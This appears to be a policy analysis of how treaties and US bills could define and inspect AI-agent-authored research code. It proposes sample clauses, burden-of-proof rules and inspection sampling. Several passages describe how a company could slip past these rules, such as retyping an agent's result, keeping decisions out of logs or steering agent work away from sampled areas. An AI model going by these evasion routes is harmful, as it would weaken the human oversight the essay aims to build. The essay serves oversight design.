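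Inspectors can't observe an intention, so the convention also uses quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. A plant that handles more than one tonne a year has to be declared, and one that handles more than ten tonnes is open to routine inspection. These thresholds only help inspectors decide where to look, so a plant can exceed either one without violating the convention.

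Purpose works less well for code. It can separate research on more capable models from work on a billing page, which would exempt a lot of ordinary engineering. But the purpose of example 5 was to improve a model and would have been the same if the researcher had found the setting by hand, so we can't use purpose to determine who directed the research.

Governments face a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which they have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Autonomy comes in degrees, as it does with code, and the talks work by consensus, so any country can block a definition that covers weapons it wants to keep. Negotiators now debate whether to require "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

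This phrase attracts support because the same standard wouldn't suit every weapon. A person has no time to approve each shot when a ship's gun is shooting down incoming missiles, but may have plenty when a drone is flying over a city. But the phrase leaves open who decides what a context requires. If a treaty on AI research asked for "appropriate human direction", a company could argue that a glance was appropriate for a routine change, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise.

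The most important decision in using a weapon is whether to attack a particular target. A change to training code involves at least five decisions, sometimes spread over days and several agents. That makes code harder to regulate than weapons in one way, but easier in another, because inspectors can read the agents' session logs. Drafters should therefore define the human role by actions a person must have taken, which an inspector can look for, rather than by a quality their involvement must have.

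### Wording in US bills

Several bills in the US Congress deal with automated AI research or with how companies use their own models. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require developers to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. One such event is evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Developers would have to report this only if they know or reasonably believe that it could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

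"Accelerate or automate" is useful because it covers both faster research and research without people. The rule also concerns what a model can do, so nobody has to count lines or commits. The words "when unprompted" are a problem. In example 5, the researcher asked the agent for a better setting, so the agent was prompted. Someone presumably started the agent in example 3 too, even though it chose its own task. Read literally, the bill would let a company automate nearly all its research without reporting it, as long as a person typed the first request. The drafters may have meant something narrower, which the Secretary could explain in the guidelines the bill requires.

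"Materially" is also vague, but vagueness matters less in a reporting rule than in a limit. The government couldn't use the reports to regulate the developer, with some exceptions, so a developer that was unsure could report at little risk.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, doesn't define automated research. Instead, it regulates a company's internal use of its largest models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer would have to publish how it decides whether to use a model internally, and normally send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. A licensed outside organization would assess how well the very largest developers handle those risks.

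According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

"Internal use" is much easier to define than authorship, and it would cover the AI's work in all five example changes if the models were large enough. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so doubling the speed of research wouldn't qualify on its own.

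The definition also refers to harmful conduct by a model with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", but the bill's 22 definitions don't cover that phrase. The bill is also not very flexible, because officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods made smaller models as capable as larger ones, the smaller models would stay outside the rules.

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) comes closest to requiring developers to disclose who did the work. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced it in August. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides's office, presents it as a direct response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The bill would apply to developers that sign an agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to have a model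 tested before release. On request, they would have to disclose how far AI had helped with or carried out the research behind that model. This could include any figures the company already keeps, an estimate of how much AI was used "without human review", and the method behind the estimate.

Asking for existing figures passes the test of using a company's own records, and asking for the method would help officials spot a misleading estimate. But the bill doesn't define human review. A company could count example 3 as reviewed because a person clicked "approve", and example 5 because a person read the number before typing it. Two companies with identical practices could therefore report very different figures. Such differences are tolerable for learning about a trend, but not for enforcing a legal limit.

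*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. A criminal ban is much stronger than any of these reporting rules and needs a more exact definition, because whether someone goes to prison should not depend on a word as vague as "materially".

None of this wording was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (*AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The same committee received Obernolte's bill in July, and LegiScan lists it as pending there (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* listed that bill as introduced, the earliest stage. By mid-September, 11 other or related AI bills had cleared committee,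 but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

IFP notes that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models that companies use internally, but that neither requires disclosures specific to automated research.

### Four illustrative clauses

The clauses below are invented examples of how a treaty could word the rival definitions. They are written for a treaty that limits "covered code" to code that a company uses to build, train or test its most capable models, so agents can still work freely on other code, such as a billing page. Example 5, the setting that a researcher typed after an agent found it, is the hardest of the five changes because nothing in the code shows that an agent was involved.

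A line-share clause could read:

> Agents shall write no more than half of the lines added to covered code in any quarter. Whoever last changed the content of a line wrote it. Renaming, moving or reformatting a line does not count as adding one. A line without a provenance record counts as agent-written.

Example 5 adds nothing to the agents' share. The sentence about renaming removes example 4 from the count, which leaves agents with 550 of 671 lines, or 82%. If the clause instead counted example 4's 600 lines as human work, the agents' share would be 43%, and a company could get under the limit by having agents reformat old human code.

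The inspector would have to show that the company was over the limit, but the company would have to produce the records, because missing records would count against it. Recording who wrote each line takes fairly little effort, but complying with the limit could mean producing much less code. If people write 20 of every 100 lines and can't write faster, the agents' output has to fall from 80 lines to 20, a cut of three-quarters. That cut would apply to bug fixes and tests as much as to research.

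A clause based on any agent content needs an exemption for autocomplete:

> A commit is agent-authored if an agent wrote or changed any part of it. A suggestion that a person accepts while typing does not count, provided the tool produced it without running code or taking other steps.

"Commit" would have to mean any saved set of changes, since some AI companies are moving away from Git. The exemption depends on how the tool produced the text, because an agent could otherwise work for two days and deliver its result as a suggestion at the cursor. If the researcher in example 5 had accepted the setting as such a suggestion, the commit would be agent-authored, but typing the same number by hand makes it human-authored. The clause is therefore easiest to avoid when an agent's research leads to a very small change, since retyping one setting takes seconds, while retyping 400 lines is tedious.

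If the treaty counts any commit an agent helped with as agent-authored, the inspector has to find the agent's involvement, which is hard if the label is missing. The burden on engineers depends on whether companies only have to report these commits or the treaty also caps them. An automatic label is enough for reporting. Under a cap, one typo corrected by an agent could use up part of the allowance, and engineers would waste time keeping their own work separate.

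A decision clause ignores who typed the code:

> A change is agent-authored if an agent chose its method and judged its results. A person chose the method only if their instructions left the agent no significant research choice.

This clause makes example 5 agent-authored, because the researcher asked only for a better setting. If the researcher had instead told the agent to try ten particular values and report the one with the lowest error, the same line of code would be human-authored, because the researcher would have chosen both the method and the standard for judging the results. In an intermediate case, the researcher might name a range and let the agent pick the ten values, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that choice was significant.

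The inspector bears the burden of proof, so a company that kept its decisions out of the logs would get the benefit of the doubt. Engineers could still let agents write everything, so the clause would barely affect ordinary work, apart from requiring them to keep logs. The inspectors would bear most of the work. If each change took two hours to judge and a company merged 1,000 a week, judging them all would take 50 full-time inspectors.

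The last clause shifts the burden to the company:

> A change to covered code is agent-authored unless the company names a person who directed the work and understood it when they accepted it. That person must be able to explain, without AI, what the change does, why its method was suitable and how they judged the results.

In example 5, a researcher who only copied the number would fail, but one who planned the experiments with the agent and checked each round could pass, even though the agent found the setting. The clause therefore treats shared work as human if the person really led it. It also gives a company no advantage for losing its logs.

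The Chemical Weapons Convention is structured similarly and covers every toxic chemical except those with a permitted purpose. The FRONTIER Act does the opposite for emergency orders, which the government must justify. That is fair when an order can shut down a model overnight, but deciding who directed a change is less drastic, and the company holds nearly all the evidence.

This clause creates the most paperwork for ordinary engineering. Even the researcher in example 1, who typed most of the code, would have to be ready to defend it. If each change needed a short explanatory note that took ten minutes to write, 1,000 changes a week would take 167 hours, the work of about four full-time employees. A leading AI company could afford that. But because agents could write the notes, inspectors would still need to question people about a sample of the changes, as in a comprehension audit. The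 clause could also misclassify careful human work if the person who did it had left the company.

The table rates the four clauses on the five tests.

| Clause | Tracks the risk | Hard to circumvent | Clear | Stays accurate | Uses site records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line share | Poorly | No | Yes | No, the share levels off | Yes, with provenance records |
| Any agent content | Poorly | No | Mostly | No, it soon covers nearly everything | Yes, if agents label their work |
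| Decision | Well | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly, from session logs |
| Presumption | Well for control, less well for speed | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly, with interviews |

The presumption clause does less about speed because a person can direct and understand work that agents have made several times faster.

### A cheap count followed by a decision test

The clauses that are easy to apply are poor measures of risk, so a treaty could use one kind of rule to decide where to inspect and another to decide who broke the treaty. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a similar combination for AI models, filtering them first by computing power and then testing their abilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses quantity in tonnes to determine where inspectors go, and purpose to determine whether a chemical is a weapon.

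For code, a company could report each month the lines merged per person and the chip-hours used by experiments that agents ran. A sharp rise in either would trigger an inspection. The inspectors would apply the decision clause to a sample of changes. The burden of proof would follow the presumption clause, so the company would have to show that a person chose the method and judged the results. The company would break the treaty only if too many of the sampled changes failed.

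Example 4 would raise the line count and might help trigger an inspection, but an inspector could clear it in minutes. Example 5 would hardly affect the line count, but its two days of experiments would show up in the chip-hours, and the decision test would then attribute it to the agent. Ordinary engineering would mostly continue as before, since a high count leads to questions rather than a penalty.

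Inspectors have to choose the sample well. Suppose a company merges 13,000 changes in a quarter and 130 of them, or 1%, resemble example 5. A random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If all 130 are among the 650 changes to training settings and methods, a random sample of 20 from that group has a 99% chance. Inspectors who sample from the right group are therefore much more likely to find one while reviewing a fifth as many changes, though a company that knew which group they sampled could put its agents' discoveries elsewhere.

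A trigger based on a rise also misses a company that is already highly automated and stays that way. A treaty could address this by adding some random inspections. False records would be harder to deal with, because the company produces both the monthly numbers and the logs. Inspectors could compare the chip-hours with a data center's electricity use, but that wouldn't show which experiments an agent had designed.

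The decision test is just as open to dispute in the second step as it was on its own, because American and Chinese inspectors could read the same log and disagree about whether a choice was significant. A joint panel could rule on such cases and publish anonymized examples, so that companies gradually learned where the boundary was. The inspections would also take time. An inspection that took as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic could finish after the model in question had helped to build its successor.

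Using a number to trigger inspections automatically does have a diplomatic advantage, because no government has to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another that it suspects of cheating, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because the demand amounts to a public accusation.

The two-step design also needs a limit on agent-led work, which could go out of date quickly. A 10% cap agreed in February 2026 would have looked generous then, but by Anthropic's own measure, Claude's share of the company's research was well above 10% by August. Governments can take years to ratify an amendment, so the limit would be better placed in a technical annex that a joint commission could revise on a fixed schedule. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar, faster procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, which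 its members used to add the Novichok agents.

The commission would need a purpose clause to guide it. If the purpose were to slow AI progress, the commission might tighten the cap as agents became more capable, even if people still understood the agents' work. If the purpose were to keep people in control, it might relax the cap for companies whose staff could explain what their agents had done.
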